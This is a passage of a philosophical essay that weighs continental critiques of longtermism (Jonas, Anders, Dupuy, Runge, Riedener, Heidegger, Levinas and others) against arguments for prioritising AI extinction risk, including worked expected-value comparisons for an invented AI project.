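Jonas's argument for the ban begins by accepting that almost everything we do unavoidably puts some interest of other people at risk. He then asks whether anyone may stake *everything* other people have. In his view, a statesman may do so in war if the alternative is his country's destruction, but not to win it a golden age, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas thinks the great technological ventures are mostly gambles of the golden-age kind, since they aim to improve a life that people could go on living without them.

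Hans Jonas argues that no one may ever act in a way that puts the existence or essence of humanity as a whole at stake. The mere possibility of that loss makes a risk unacceptable, and no prospect of benefit can make it acceptable.

Since nobody can foresee the effects of new technology reliably, Jonas adds a "heuristic of fear". Part of its purpose is to find out what we value. We notice that something is precious when we imagine losing it, much as people wouldn't talk about the sanctity of life if there were no murder. It also includes a rule for decisions, that a bad forecast takes precedence over a good one. He gives three reasons for the rule:

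- Evolution proceeds by small changes and can discard its mistakes, but engineers make large changes quickly, and one mistake may be beyond repair.
- Technical developments gather momentum. We choose the first step freely and can hardly refuse the later ones.
- Our inheritance from evolution includes our ability to tell good from bad. If we damage that ability, we can't use it to notice the damage.

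Jonas describes the result as a reversal of Descartes, who treated whatever he could doubt as false. Jonas wants us to treat a doubtful catastrophe as certain when we decide what to do.

Jonas expected people to mock those who followed this advice. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his reply that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would therefore be very unjust to laugh at the alarmists when things turn out well. He is right about successful warnings, but things also turn out well after a false alarm, and he gives no way of telling the two apart. Ben Chugg's charge that longtermism is irrefutable also applies to Jonas.

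Fear on this scale can also lead to bad politics. Jonas wondered whether a well-informed tyranny might handle an ecological crisis better than a democracy, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public. Critics accused him of eco-authoritarianism. Torres fears that people who expect a utopia of astronomical value will excuse terrible means. Jonas had given up on utopia and did not tally future lives, yet he too considered measures he would normally have rejected.

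Müller remarks in a note that Bostrom's definition of existential risk isn't really new, because its content is already in Jonas. This is half right, since both men worry about extinction and about a humanity that survives in a ruined form. But Bostrom wants to leave room for posthuman beings, whereas Jonas thinks a radical change in human nature could destroy the essence he wants to protect. A treatment that made us all immortal and much cleverer might realise humanity's potential on Bostrom's definition but violate Jonas's ban.

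### Anders on making and imagining

Jonas asks people to fear the right things, and Anders explains in *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956) why they find this hard. He thinks we can produce far more than we can imagine, and imagine more than we can feel. He calls the mismatch between these abilities the "Promethean gap". A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but each member can perhaps picture only ten of the dead and mourn only one. In his later theses on the atomic age, Anders calls us "inverted utopians" because we cannot imagine what we make, while ordinary utopians have the opposite problem of being unable to make what they imagine.

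The gap differs from ignorance because the crew may know how many people live in the city and still go ahead. Anders calls such effects "supraliminal", meaning too big to notice, just as some sounds are too quiet to hear. He proposes that people practise imagining more and have the courage to fear for later generations as well as for themselves.

Longtermists also think that most people respond to a million deaths much as they do to a thousand, so they rely on calculation where feeling fails. Anders distrusted this approach because the people who planned nuclear war relied on calculation too. Imagination and calculation could work together, though, because a person who has imagined a single burned city may take the figures more seriously.

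Anders also wrote about machines that people trust more than themselves. He retells a story from the Korean War in which the American government took the decision about escalation from General MacArthur and gave it to an "electric brain". He saw this as an example of what he called Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel at being less perfect than their own products. His gap describes rather well an engineer who says that her system might kill everyone and returns to work on it the next morning. But the gap is not evidence that the system can kill everyone, since people may also feel little about a danger because it is small.

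In a parable by Anders, Noah is tired of warning people who won't listen. He puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd that he is weeping for the people who will die tomorrow, because nobody will be left to weep after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that the prophecy may turn out false. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford, has often retold this story and based a theory on it.

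### Dupuy's case against the precautionary principle

European law has a rule, the precautionary principle, for dangers that nobody can measure. In the version Dupuy quoted in a 2005 paper at Stanford, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment. (He credits this wording to the Maastricht Treaty, but the treaty only names the principle, and the wording comes from a French law of 1995.) Dupuy asks how a measure can be proportionate to unknown damage.

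His first main criticism is that the principle treats uncertainty as a gap in present knowledge that research might fill. Ecosystems, he argues, withstand damage for a long time and then collapse at a threshold, and the warning comes only when it is too late. In technical systems, small early accidents can grow until they determine the direction of development. Sometimes we don't even know that we are ignorant of something, and then we can't tell whether the conditions for applying the principle are met.

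Dupuy's second criticism uses the idea of moral luck. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, you should bet on black, and drawing a white ball doesn't show that you bet badly. But we judge a drunk driver who kills a child at a crossing differently from one who skids over the same crossing when it is empty, though both took the same risk. Dupuy thinks humanity has taken a risk of this sort with its technology, and that only the outcome will show whether it was right. That may be so, but the driver has to decide whether to drive before he knows the outcome, and after an extinction nobody would be left to judge.

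The criticism Dupuy considers most important is that disbelief, rather than uncertainty, stops us from acting. People often know that a disaster is coming and still don't believe it. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that war had seemed to him both probable and impossible before August 1914. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy cites Primo Levi's account of the many European Jews who refused to believe in industrial extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi explained their refusal with an old German adage that what is morally impossible cannot exist. Successful prevention makes disbelief worse, because a disaster that never happens continues to seem impossible and the effort to stop it looks wasted.

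This diagnosis fits climate change better than AI. Dupuy says experts know that his warnings about energy and climate are true. AI researchers disagree about whether their systems could cause human extinction, so a politician who hesitates may simply be unsure whom to believe.

Dupuy says very little about AI in the Stanford paper. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and then discusses nanotechnology himself. He also doesn't always treat extinction as the worst outcome. *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (Dupuy, 2022) suggests that we should perhaps most fear a long downward spiral in which people adapt to ever worse misery and oppression. Someone who reads him this way could accept the risk claim about AI and still put other dangers first.

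### A catastrophe already written

Dupuy finds what he calls an aporia, a problem with no solution, in Jonas. When the stakes are this high, we must judge our technologies by their consequences, so we have a duty to foresee them. But the technological power that makes foresight necessary also makes it impossible, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Dupuy therefore thinks our situation requires consequentialism but makes it unworkable, whereas continental critics are usually pictured as rejecting it.

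We normally picture the future as branching, and we use warnings to decide which branch to avoid. Dupuy thinks people don't fear a catastrophe they see as only one possible branch. His solution, which he calls "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the future as fixed, imagine ourselves living after the catastrophe, and look back from there at what we are doing now. He calls this way of thinking about time "projected time".

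In projected time, a forecaster has to allow for the effect of her own forecast. If she announces heavy traffic for Saturday, drivers may leave on Friday and prove her wrong. She needs a fixed point, a forecast that comes true once everyone has heard it and reacted. Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, in which planners tried to describe a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to bring about.

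Catastrophes seem to have no fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays true once people believe it. If a forecaster says the catastrophe is certain and people believe her, they prevent it and she was wrong. If she says it won't happen, they do nothing and it happens.

Dupuy answers that the prophecy should leave room for an accident. The forecaster describes a catastrophe repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident". Dupuy calls the probability of that accident ε, and argues that the deterrent works with probability 1 − ε because it could fail with probability ε. If ε were zero, nobody would have anything to fear and the deterrent would stop working. Two nuclear powers, for example, may stay careful because each knows that a false alarm could still start a war.

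The example is persuasive, but it doesn't seem to require a fixed future. An ordinary forecaster can say that the risk is one in a hundred if people stay afraid and much higher if they relax. Dupuy would reject this translation because he thinks the accident is already part of the future, not one of two possible branches. He describes that future as partly indeterminate, rather like a superposition in quantum mechanics. He admits that these ideas are difficult, which is a problem for a theory meant to overcome public disbelief. Believing that a catastrophe is fated may also make people despair and do nothing. Most warnings about AI are ordinary conditional claims, such as "if companies build a certain kind of system, it may kill us," and readers can act on them without any theory of time.

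### Runge's virtue ethics of survival

Jonas needed purposes in nature as a whole. Richard Friedrich Runge, a philosopher in Kiel, tries to do with less, using the work of the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Runge (2024), in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism*, argues as follows:

- Whether a living thing is good of its kind depends on how its species lives. A good deer runs fast, and a good goose warns the flock.
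- A correct description of how a species lives can't be one that would make the species die out if its members followed it.
- Human beings know that they can affect whether later generations survive, so the fate of those generations belongs to the description of human life.
- So nothing counts as a human virtue if we know that living by it would eventually lead to our extinction.

For the second step, Runge imagines a description of mute swans in which each pair lays a single egg in a lifetime. The population would halve in every generation, so this can't be how swans are supposed to live. A description of a species also has to account for the normal dangers of its habitat. A fast deer that steps into the only trap in the forest is unlucky, but a deer too slow to escape wolves is defective. An asteroid would have been like the trap a thousand years ago, but today it would be more like the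 wolves, because we know about asteroids and could in principle deflect them.

The third step extends this to the far future. Runge imagines Martians who always try to kill their grandchildren. They reproduce, but their species dies out if they behave as is normal for them, so we couldn't call the trait good even if nearly all of them had it. He adds that the same would be true if they built robots to hunt down distant descendants, or knowingly used up what those descendants would need to survive.

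Runge calls the resulting view longtermism, and it meets MacAskill's mild definition. It is "minimal" because it doesn't require that there be many future people or that they be especially happy, and "humanist" because it concerns our own species' descendants. He classes Jonas as the same sort of longtermist. The possibility of conscious software, which is very important to the largest longtermist estimates, does not strengthen the argument. In another article, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, Runge argues that virtue ethics supports more scepticism than utilitarianism does about robots that claim a human-like moral status.

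Runge doesn't think morality requires us to maximise anything, so he can say that a compassionate person may sometimes give money to a homeless man instead of an organisation that works on existential risk. He thinks people who only calculate may lose the empathy that makes them good. He treats the survival of the species as a key moral priority, but he names modern capitalism, rather than AI, as arguably the greatest threat to our long-term survival.

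Runge's account of why extinction would be bad is harder to accept. If our greed wiped out humanity, he writes, this would be bad because it would show that many of us were vicious or that our societies didn't work. Avoiding extinction matters to us, on this view, as a condition of our own good life. Most people would say the reverse, that such greed is a vice because of what it does to others. The argument is also vague where an AI developer would most need guidance. Runge requires us to respond to dangers as far as we can know about them, but doesn't say how cautious a virtuous engineer should be about a danger that half her colleagues consider imaginary.

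### One AI project, four decisions

Jonas's and Dupuy's rules can be compared with expected value in an invented case. A company can switch on an AI system that will almost certainly find cures for several diseases and save 100 million people now alive, but that has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Eight billion people are alive, and if humanity survives, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

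If we count only people alive now, the cures save an expected 99.9 million lives and the risk carries an expected loss of 8 million, so the company should go ahead. Counting future lives adds an expected loss of 0.1% of 10¹⁴, or 100 billion, so the company should stop. The table also shows how changing the details affects the result.

| Project | Expected value, people alive now | Expected value, with future lives | Jonas's ban | Dupuy's method |
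|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Go ahead (+92 million) | Stop (−100 billion) | Stop | Stop |
| The extinction risk is only one in a trillion | Go ahead (+100 million) | Go ahead (+100 million) | Stop | No clear answer |
| Success also opens up space, for 10¹⁸ future lives | Go ahead (+92 million) | Go ahead (+10¹⁸) | Stop | Stop |
| Success also removes a 1% extinction risk from a pandemic | Go ahead (+172 million) | Go ahead (+900 billion) | Unclear | No clear answer |

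Dupuy doesn't apply his method to single projects, so the last column is an extrapolation. In the basic case, someone who looks back from the catastrophe sees that switching on the system caused it, and concludes that the company shouldn't have switched it on. When the risk is one in a trillion, the catastrophe may not be credible enough for the method to apply. In the pandemic case, one could look back from either of two catastrophes, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

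In the basic case, longtermists and Jonas both reject the view that only present lives count. Critics who use Jonas to attack longtermism should recognize that both views will often give reasons to oppose reckless AI projects.

Jonas is stricter than the longtermist in two of the other cases. When the risk of extinction is one in a trillion, the longtermist accepts the gamble because it loses only a hundred expected future lives, whereas Jonas forbids it as long as extinction is possible at all. When success would open space to settlement, the longtermist accepts a 0.1% risk of killing everyone for the sake of a bigger future. Jonas forbids this too, because he rules out betting humanity's existence on a golden age, however big.

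But a longtermist might also wait before switching the system on. Suppose that ten more years of safety work would halve the risk. That would save 0.05% of 10¹⁸ lives, or 5 × 10¹⁴. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose about a hundred-millionth of it, or 10¹⁰ lives, and delaying the cures would lose at most another 100 million. So the longtermist would wait too, and would disagree with Jonas only about whether to accept the risk that waiting can't remove.

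The one-in-a-trillion case is also a problem for Jonas's admirers. Critics call longtermists fanatical, but in this case Jonas too lets a tiny chance of extinction outweigh 100 million lives, and he does so without any estimate that could turn out to be too high. A critic who uses Jonas's ban and also objects to fanaticism needs a threshold below which a risk no longer counts. Jonas could say that he means only dangers backed by a serious scientific case, but someone would then have to judge how serious the case is, and that judgement looks a lot like a credence.

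### Risks on both sides

In the pandemic case, either switching the system on or leaving it off might end humanity. If the mere possibility of extinction makes an option unacceptable, neither is permissible. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle in general, arguing that, taken strictly, it forbids every course of action, including the precautions.

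Jonas's followers could reply that the ban covers only what people put at risk by *acting*, so it applies to the company's gamble with humanity but not to a natural pandemic. But Jonas also says that there must continue to be a humanity, and a person who takes that seriously can't let a disease destroy it just because she didn't cause the disease. Jonas allows a statesman to risk everything to escape destruction, which suggests that the company may go ahead, but the word "never" in his ban suggests that it may not.

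The most natural way to repair Jonas's principle is to choose whichever option makes extinction less likely. This still doesn't count lives, so it keeps most of what Jonas wanted. But it requires people to compare, for example, a 0.1% risk with a 1% risk, using the kind of estimate that many continental critics distrust. It also brings Jonas close to maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

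The repair also gives AI companies an excuse. A developer who wants to gamble for profit can always claim that her system will prevent some worse disaster, or that a more careless rival will build it if she doesn't. Jonas could answer with his heuristic of fear, under which she should trust the forecast of harm from her own system over the hopeful forecast about what it will prevent. This is sound advice for someone with money at stake. But her claim about the careless rival is also a forecast of harm, and the heuristic doesn't determine which of two such forecasts should take priority.

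## Phenomenological and existentialist objections

The premise that future people count as much as present people requires us to judge from no particular place or time. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called this the point of view of the universe. From this point of view, a life in the year one million matters as much as a neighbor's life today. Several critics think this viewpoint leaves out something a moral theory needs.

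Phenomenology is the study of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. Edmund Husserl founded it in Germany around 1900, and his assistant Heidegger used it to ask what it is to exist as someone who will die. An actuary can tell a sixty-year-old smoker what share of people like him will die within ten years. The figure may be correct, but it doesn't convey what it is like for him to face his own death, or why the thought of it makes him ring his daughter tonight. Phenomenologists hold that the actuary's knowledge can't replace the smoker's. Existentialists add that he has to make sense of his life himself, since nothing guarantees it a purpose. This doesn't refute P1, because the smoker can still agree that his death is no worse than anyone else's.

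### Riedener on authenticity and meaning

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the Swiss analytic philosopher Stefan Riedener argues from the first-person standpoint that we have reason to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. He criticizes only strong longtermism, and for the sake of argument he grants most of its other assumptions, including its acceptance of bets on tiny probabilities. In his main example, the United States can spend money on helping Ukraine or on AI safety. Under strong longtermism, the 43 million Ukrainians hardly matter to the decision.

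Riedener first rejects some simpler ways to defend our preference for the present. If a good lost 0.01% of its importance with every year of delay, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people a million years from now. But time alone doesn't seem to matter. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you'd have no less reason to buy your partner a birthday present for "tomorrow". Ties of family, friendship and gratitude do matter, but they only raise some people above strangers. A quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything, so Riedener needs a reason to rank far-future people *below* present strangers.

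Riedener makes two assumptions that he admits are controversial. One is an objective list theory of welfare, on which a life goes well partly because it contains things like friendship, achievement and virtue, whatever the person feels about them. The other is that far-future lives will differ radically from ours in ways we can't foresee. Longtermists often say this themselves, and Bostrom describes such lives as "Beyond dreams. Beyond imagination." For example, Riedener imagines "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields.

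His argument from authenticity then runs:

- Acting for the sake of something valuable is inauthentic if you don't genuinely appreciate what makes it valuable.
- We can't appreciate, or even name, most of what will make far-future lives good.
- So acting for the sake of those lives is inauthentic, much more so than acting for people alive today.
- The inauthenticity of an act counts against it or weakens the reasons for it.
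- So, other things being equal, we have stronger reason to care about the welfare of people alive today.

Riedener illustrates the first step with the example of Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne. She took it up through a former partner, finds the sitting tedious and feels at home only in her dance classes. Something is wrong with her life even if Zen is as valuable as she tells her students. A donor to Oxfam is in a better position because, although she can't know exactly what her money will do, she knows the kinds of things that make present lives good and cares about them. Someone who gives to benefit whoever lives in the year one million can only care about "welfare", whatever that turns out to be.

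The argument from meaning starts with a sperm donor, Egan, and a single mother, Djamila. Their daughter Imani grows up happy. When Egan meets her fifty years later, he says that her life gives as much meaning to his as to Djamila's. Riedener thinks this is plainly false, and would still be false even if Egan had once, by chance, hailed the taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over.

- The good you do adds meaning to your life to the extent that it manifests you, meaning your values, talents and character.
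- Whatever is good about a life a million years from now will be almost entirely accidental from your point of view.
- So helping to bring it about adds much less meaning to your life than helping people now does.
- You have reason to live a meaningful life, and so you have stronger reason to help people now.

Riedener's point resembles Wenzlhuemer's complaint that nobody can trace effects across millennia, but it would hold even with perfect foresight. Even if Egan could have predicted exactly how Djamila would raise Imani, the upbringing would still be Djamila's work.

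### Does the argument permit partiality?

The Turin philosophers Andina and Sacco (2023), in *Emotions for Future People*, trace our neglect of the far future mainly to two features of our emotions. We feel more for a victim we can identify, and we feel less empathy for people who are different from us. These features may explain the neglect, but they don't yet justify it. They also make people ignore a famine until they see a photograph of one starving child, and few would say that excuses ignoring the famine.

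Riedener wants to show that partiality is justified. He first answers the charge that worrying about authenticity is self-indulgent by arguing that morality can't demand a life cut off from everything that moves you. He compares such a life to that of Marx's alienated worker, who has no real connection to the product. This argument would make partiality permissible, but he goes further with the example of Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a gift for improving schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to improve Chinese factory farms. She stays because she cares about girls' education in Eritrea, not because she wants a meaningful life, and Riedener thinks her choice may well be admirable.

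A longtermist will object that the gap is rarely slight. Riedener agrees that far-future people would still dominate even if we counted them a hundred thousand times less. He says that at some point people alive today should take "lexical priority", so that no number of far-future people outweighs them. He doesn't specify that point, because he thinks we have to weigh such things over a whole life.

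Riedener may concede too much here. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives. Dividing by a hundred thousand leaves 0.001 lives, and bednets save 25 times as many for the same money. AI safety still comes out ahead only on the larger estimates, which depend on space settlers and digital beings. Those beings would presumably resemble us least, so by Riedener's reasoning they should get the largest discount.

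A simpler case raises a problem for Riedener's idea of authenticity. Suppose an atheist gives money to rebuild a church in Ukraine. She has no access to what makes worship valuable and privately finds it a little absurd, but she cares about the parishioners, who want their church back, and her gift is sincere. If so, someone who wants schmusic to have listeners could be equally sincere. Riedener could answer that the atheist knows what it is like to lose a beloved building, whereas nobody knows what schmusic is like. That is a fair answer, but it makes the difference between the two cases one of degree.

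The argument is also stronger against promoting future happiness than against preventing future misery. We can't imagine experiencing magnetic concerts, but we understand a prison camp well enough. Riedener admits that if hedonism were true, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future, and pain is just as familiar. His point about authenticity therefore does little to weaken the case for preventing a permanent dictatorship, though his point about meaning still applies.

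I think the main limitation of both arguments is that they concern how a life goes for the person who lives it. Riedener's leading example is a choice made by the United States, which has no such life. Moving a billion dollars into AI safety wouldn't estrange American taxpayers from anything they value, and giving $100 won't hollow out a donor's life either. Riedener more or less accepts this. He says that even quite considerable longtermist action wouldn't make our lives inauthentic, and that the United States should probably spend more on AI safety. His argument permits Kaya to refuse to organise her whole life around the far future, but gives little guidance on where the next $100 should go.

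The objection also doesn't apply to AI safety work done for the sake of people already alive. An engineer who fears a catastrophe in 2045 is thinking of friendships and careers she understands well.

### What extinction would do to present lives

Meaning also gives us a reason to prevent extinction. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks you would lose interest in much of what you do. A researcher would have little reason to look for a cancer treatment that needs forty years of work, and someone building schools would be building them for the last pupils. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, our projects and relationships draw much of their meaning from what Scheffler calls the "collective afterlife", the idea that other people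 will exist after us.

Extinction in our lifetimes would be worse, because it would end every project and relationship at once. Anyone who uses meaning to argue against longtermism therefore has to count extinction among the greatest threats to meaning. But Scheffler's argument supports the priority claim much better than it supports strong longtermism. Kaya needs people to live after her, but whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ of them ever live makes little difference to her schools.

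Riedener suggests that the flourishing of our species may have a value of its own, beyond the welfare of its members. But he doubts that this value could outweigh all nearer concerns, since the far future seemed overwhelmingly important because of the number of people in it.

### Simulated minds and the lived body

German distinguishes *Körper*, the body a doctor weighs, from *Leib*, the body as you live in it, which gets tired or reaches for a cup. Phenomenologists, above all Maurice Merleau-Ponty in France, argue that experience depends on the lived body. A shelf, for example, is high for someone who has to stretch to reach it. They therefore deny that the body is merely a container for the mind.

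Estimates that include simulated minds assume that a person could exist as software. *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes Bostrom's line "your body is a deathtrap" as an example of how transhumanists dismiss the body. The essay draws partly on Janina Loh, a philosopher of technology who then worked in Vienna. Loh (2018), in *Die Propheten der Übersteigerung*, writes that classical humanists saw the body as a limit on what a person can control, whereas transhumanists see its limits as flaws to remove. According to Tretter, the theologian and philosopher Anna Puzio similarly finds that transhumanists consider the vulnerable, mortal body deficient.

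In *Feministische Ansätze im Trans- und Posthumanismus* (2019), an article in the Bern journal *genderstudies*, Loh describes the ideas behind mind uploading. "Technological posthumanists" mainly want to create an artificial superintelligence that will succeed humanity. They consider the mind the essence of a human being and think it consists entirely of information, so it could leave its "organic shell" for an artificial body. Loh contrasts them with "critical posthumanists", who try to recover the difference between *Körper* and *Leib*.

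Loh doesn't mention longtermism in either article; Fritz applies Loh's criticism to it. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a working paper from Antwerp, provides a link by calling effective altruism a Trojan horse for transhumanism. But the criticism only partly applies to longtermism. Loh complains that most transhumanists think about improving individuals and lose sight of society. Longtermists are open to nearly the opposite complaint, since they think about humanity as a whole and tend to lose sight of individuals.

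Bostrom's figures depend heavily on simulated minds. He gives three lower estimates of the possible future, and the last column gives the result for each when extinction risk falls by one millionth of a percentage point, the reduction he uses.

| Who lives in the future | Possible lives | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated minds throughout the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
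| Biological humans on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |

Leaving out simulated minds lowers the estimate by twenty orders of magnitude, and leaving out space lowers it by another sixteen. People who compare only the top and bottom rows, which is easy to do with the figures Fritz quotes, wrongly attribute the whole difference to simulated minds. Even the bottom row is a hundred times larger than Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and on that estimate spending on AI safety still does more good than spending on bednets.

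The embodiment objection therefore can't overturn the priority claim on its own. Combined with doubts about space settlement, it leads to the low estimates, and under those estimates evidence about P4 and P5 can still change the ranking.

Longtermists can also reply that a simulated person needn't be a bodiless intellect. Engineers could give her a simulated body that gets tired, in a simulated room with a high shelf, and the phenomenologist would have to explain why this doesn't count as a lived body. Longtermists can also appeal to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and she talks and behaves as before. It is hard to say at which neuron her experience would stop. A critic can answer that she might go on talking while her experience fades, or that no chip could do everything a living cell does, and the dispute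 remains unsettled.

Doubting that simulated minds are possible does little to weaken the longtermist argument, since even a one-in-a-trillion credence in them leaves 10⁴⁰ expected lives. A critic has to be practically certain that such minds are impossible, or reject fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of enough value can outweigh a certain, smaller good. Rejecting fanaticism does not require a theory of the body.

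If Loh's critics of uploading are right, their view gives them more reason to fear an AI takeover. A longtermist who counts artificial minds might be consoled if flourishing machines replaced humanity, but someone who thinks that nobody would be living those machines' lives would regard the outcome as extinction.

### Heidegger on the world as a stockpile

In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger argues that modern technology is, beyond its machines, a way in which things appear to us as stock that we can order, store and use. He calls this stock *Bestand*, usually translated as "standing reserve", and this way of seeing *Gestell*, or "enframing".

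Heidegger contrasts an old wooden bridge, which lets people cross the Rhine and leaves the river as it is, with a hydroelectric plant, which turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. Even the beautiful Rhine of the tourist brochures, in his account, is something the holiday industry supplies on demand. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for the timber industry whether he knows it or not. People also become stock to be used, and Heidegger points to the phrase "human resources" as an example.

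Heidegger worries less about lethal machines than about people coming to see everything as a stock of resources and forgetting that it could appear in any other way. In a 1955 speech in his home town, he suggested that an uncanny change threatens the world precisely if the hydrogen bombs do *not* go off.

Bostrom's idea of "astronomical waste" closely fits Heidegger's description. *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes his estimate that every century of delay in settling our local supercluster loses about 10³⁸ human lives, while the stars burn and nobody uses their energy. On this view a galaxy is an untapped reserve, like the Rhine before the dam. The comparison extrapolates from Heidegger's lecture, and it fits Bostrom's hopes for settling space much better than it fits a wish to keep ten billion people alive on Earth.

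Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who write from North America, use other parts of Heidegger in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They find it strange that researchers on existential risk never discuss what "existential" means. From *Being and Time* (1927) they take the idea that human beings are involved with the world and with each other before they start observing it, and that care belongs to this involvement. Their argument against Bostrom can be put like this:

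- We care about people and projects as beings who can lose them and who will die.
- Bostrom wants humanity to develop into posthuman beings who have escaped this condition.
- So he would protect our existence by removing what makes it the existence of someone who cares.

They call this an attempt to "de-existentialize the human". They quote the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that a being without anxiety would be infinite, and that the idea of such a being contradicts itself. They also ask whether chess is still a game when one player is a program that always wins.

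Removing one danger, however, doesn't remove finitude. Eradicating smallpox did not make people any less finite, and preventing an AI catastrophe would still leave them with illness, bereavement and failure. Even a posthuman who lived for ten thousand years could lose a friend. The argument from finitude counts only against Bostrom's hopes for what comes after the danger.

Schuster and Woods draw their criticism of calculation from the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, who accuses Bostrom of "a logic of appropriation, extension, survival, and calculus". They think Bostrom's emphasis on intelligence invites people to rank some lives above others. Colebrook is also suspicious of Heidegger, because he holds that animals are "poor in world" and only humans fully have a world. Schuster and Woods concede that nobody reasons without calculation and that institutions of justice must calculate rights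 and obligations, but they object to making calculation sovereign and to extending risk management to cosmic scales.

That concession seems right to me, and Heidegger's own record supports it. In a 1949 lecture in Bremen, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. A concept that groups a combine harvester with Auschwitz leaves out what happened to the victims, which is the difference that matters most. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933, and many readers think the remark evades that history.

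Levinas, a Jewish philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, gives a better account of why we calculate. For him, ethics begins when another person faces me and I find myself responsible for her before I have agreed to anything. If there were only two of us, my responsibility would have no limit. But there is always a third person who also has a claim on me, so I have to compare people who can't be compared, and Levinas thinks justice and calculation begin with this comparison. A nurse who counts the remaining doses in a crowded ward is making such a comparison without treating her patients as stock.

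Heidegger's followers also need to explain why they wouldn't put extinction first. On his account, nothing can appear as anything, whether a river, a god or a supply of water pressure, unless beings like us exist. Extinction would end the technological way of seeing along with every alternative to it. If humanity survives, people who see the world as a stock of resources might still learn to see it differently.

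### Phenomenologists on later generations

Philosophy that starts from first-person experience can extend to future people. Levinas wrote that being responsible means working for a time after one's own, without expecting to see the result. The Italian philosopher Ferdinando Menga builds on Levinas in his work on justice between generations. He argues that future people have a claim on us before any contract, so the claim doesn't depend on whether they could take part in one. His work shows that the Levinasian tradition can support duties to people we will never meet, even though a Levinasian critic might object that 10²⁴ expected lives have no face.

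Hannah Arendt, another of Heidegger's students, starts from birth rather than death. Each newcomer can begin something nobody foresaw, a capacity she calls "natality". In *The Human Condition* (1958), she was struck by a reporter's comment that the first satellite was a step towards escaping our imprisonment on Earth. One could use her idea of natality to argue that adding up future lives treats people as interchangeable, when they matter because each is a new beginning. A longtermist could agree about natality and add that extinction would end it.

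Matthias Fritsch, a German-born philosopher in Montreal, develops an alternative in *Taking Turns with the Earth* (2018). He argues that birth and mortality tie each person to past and future generations. We can't repay our predecessors, so we pass on what we received. Since nobody can divide the Earth among generations, he compares it to a political office that people hold in turn and must leave fit for the next holder.

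Fritsch's main concern is the environment, so applying his turn-taking model to AI extends his argument. The model would give a strong reason to prevent extinction, because a generation that destroys humanity takes the last turn, and this reason doesn't grow with the number of turns still to come. The model has more trouble with distant harms. If we bury waste that will leak in three thousand years, about a hundred generations will receive the Earth in good order before one is poisoned. To explain why this wrongs the people who drink the water, Fritsch has to say that we owe something to every later generation, not only the next. Distance in time then no longer excuses us, as the first half of P1 says.

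## Critical theory and the charge of ideology

Heidegger thought that people had come to treat the world as a stockpile without anyone deciding to. Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno, who both directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, also worried about thinking that treats everything as material, but they asked who gains power from it. Critics who follow them ask the same question about longtermism, and many conclude that it is an ideology.

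### Ideology and instrumental reason

Critical theorists use "ideology" to mean a set of beliefs that misleads people about their society and so helps some of them keep power over others. This is narrower than the everyday sense of any firm set of political beliefs. The people who spread an ideology usually believe it themselves. Karl Marx's discussion of the wage contract is the classic example. A worker and a factory owner sign as free and equal parties, and legally they are. But the worker has to sell her labour to somebody by the end of the month, whereas the owner can wait. Anyone who looks only at the contract will miss this. Adorno held that an ideology mixes truth with falsehood, so a critic has to separate them.

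To show that a belief is ideological, a critic has to show both that it misleads and that it supports somebody's power. It isn't enough that the belief suits the powerful. Airlines, for example, benefit from passengers' correct belief that flying is safer than driving.

Horkheimer used "instrumental reason" to mean the ability to find the best means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. A good timetable planner can get a trainload of wheat or a trainload of prisoners to its destination on time. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer accepts this skill but objects to treating it as the whole of reason, because then nobody can say that one end is more reasonable than another.

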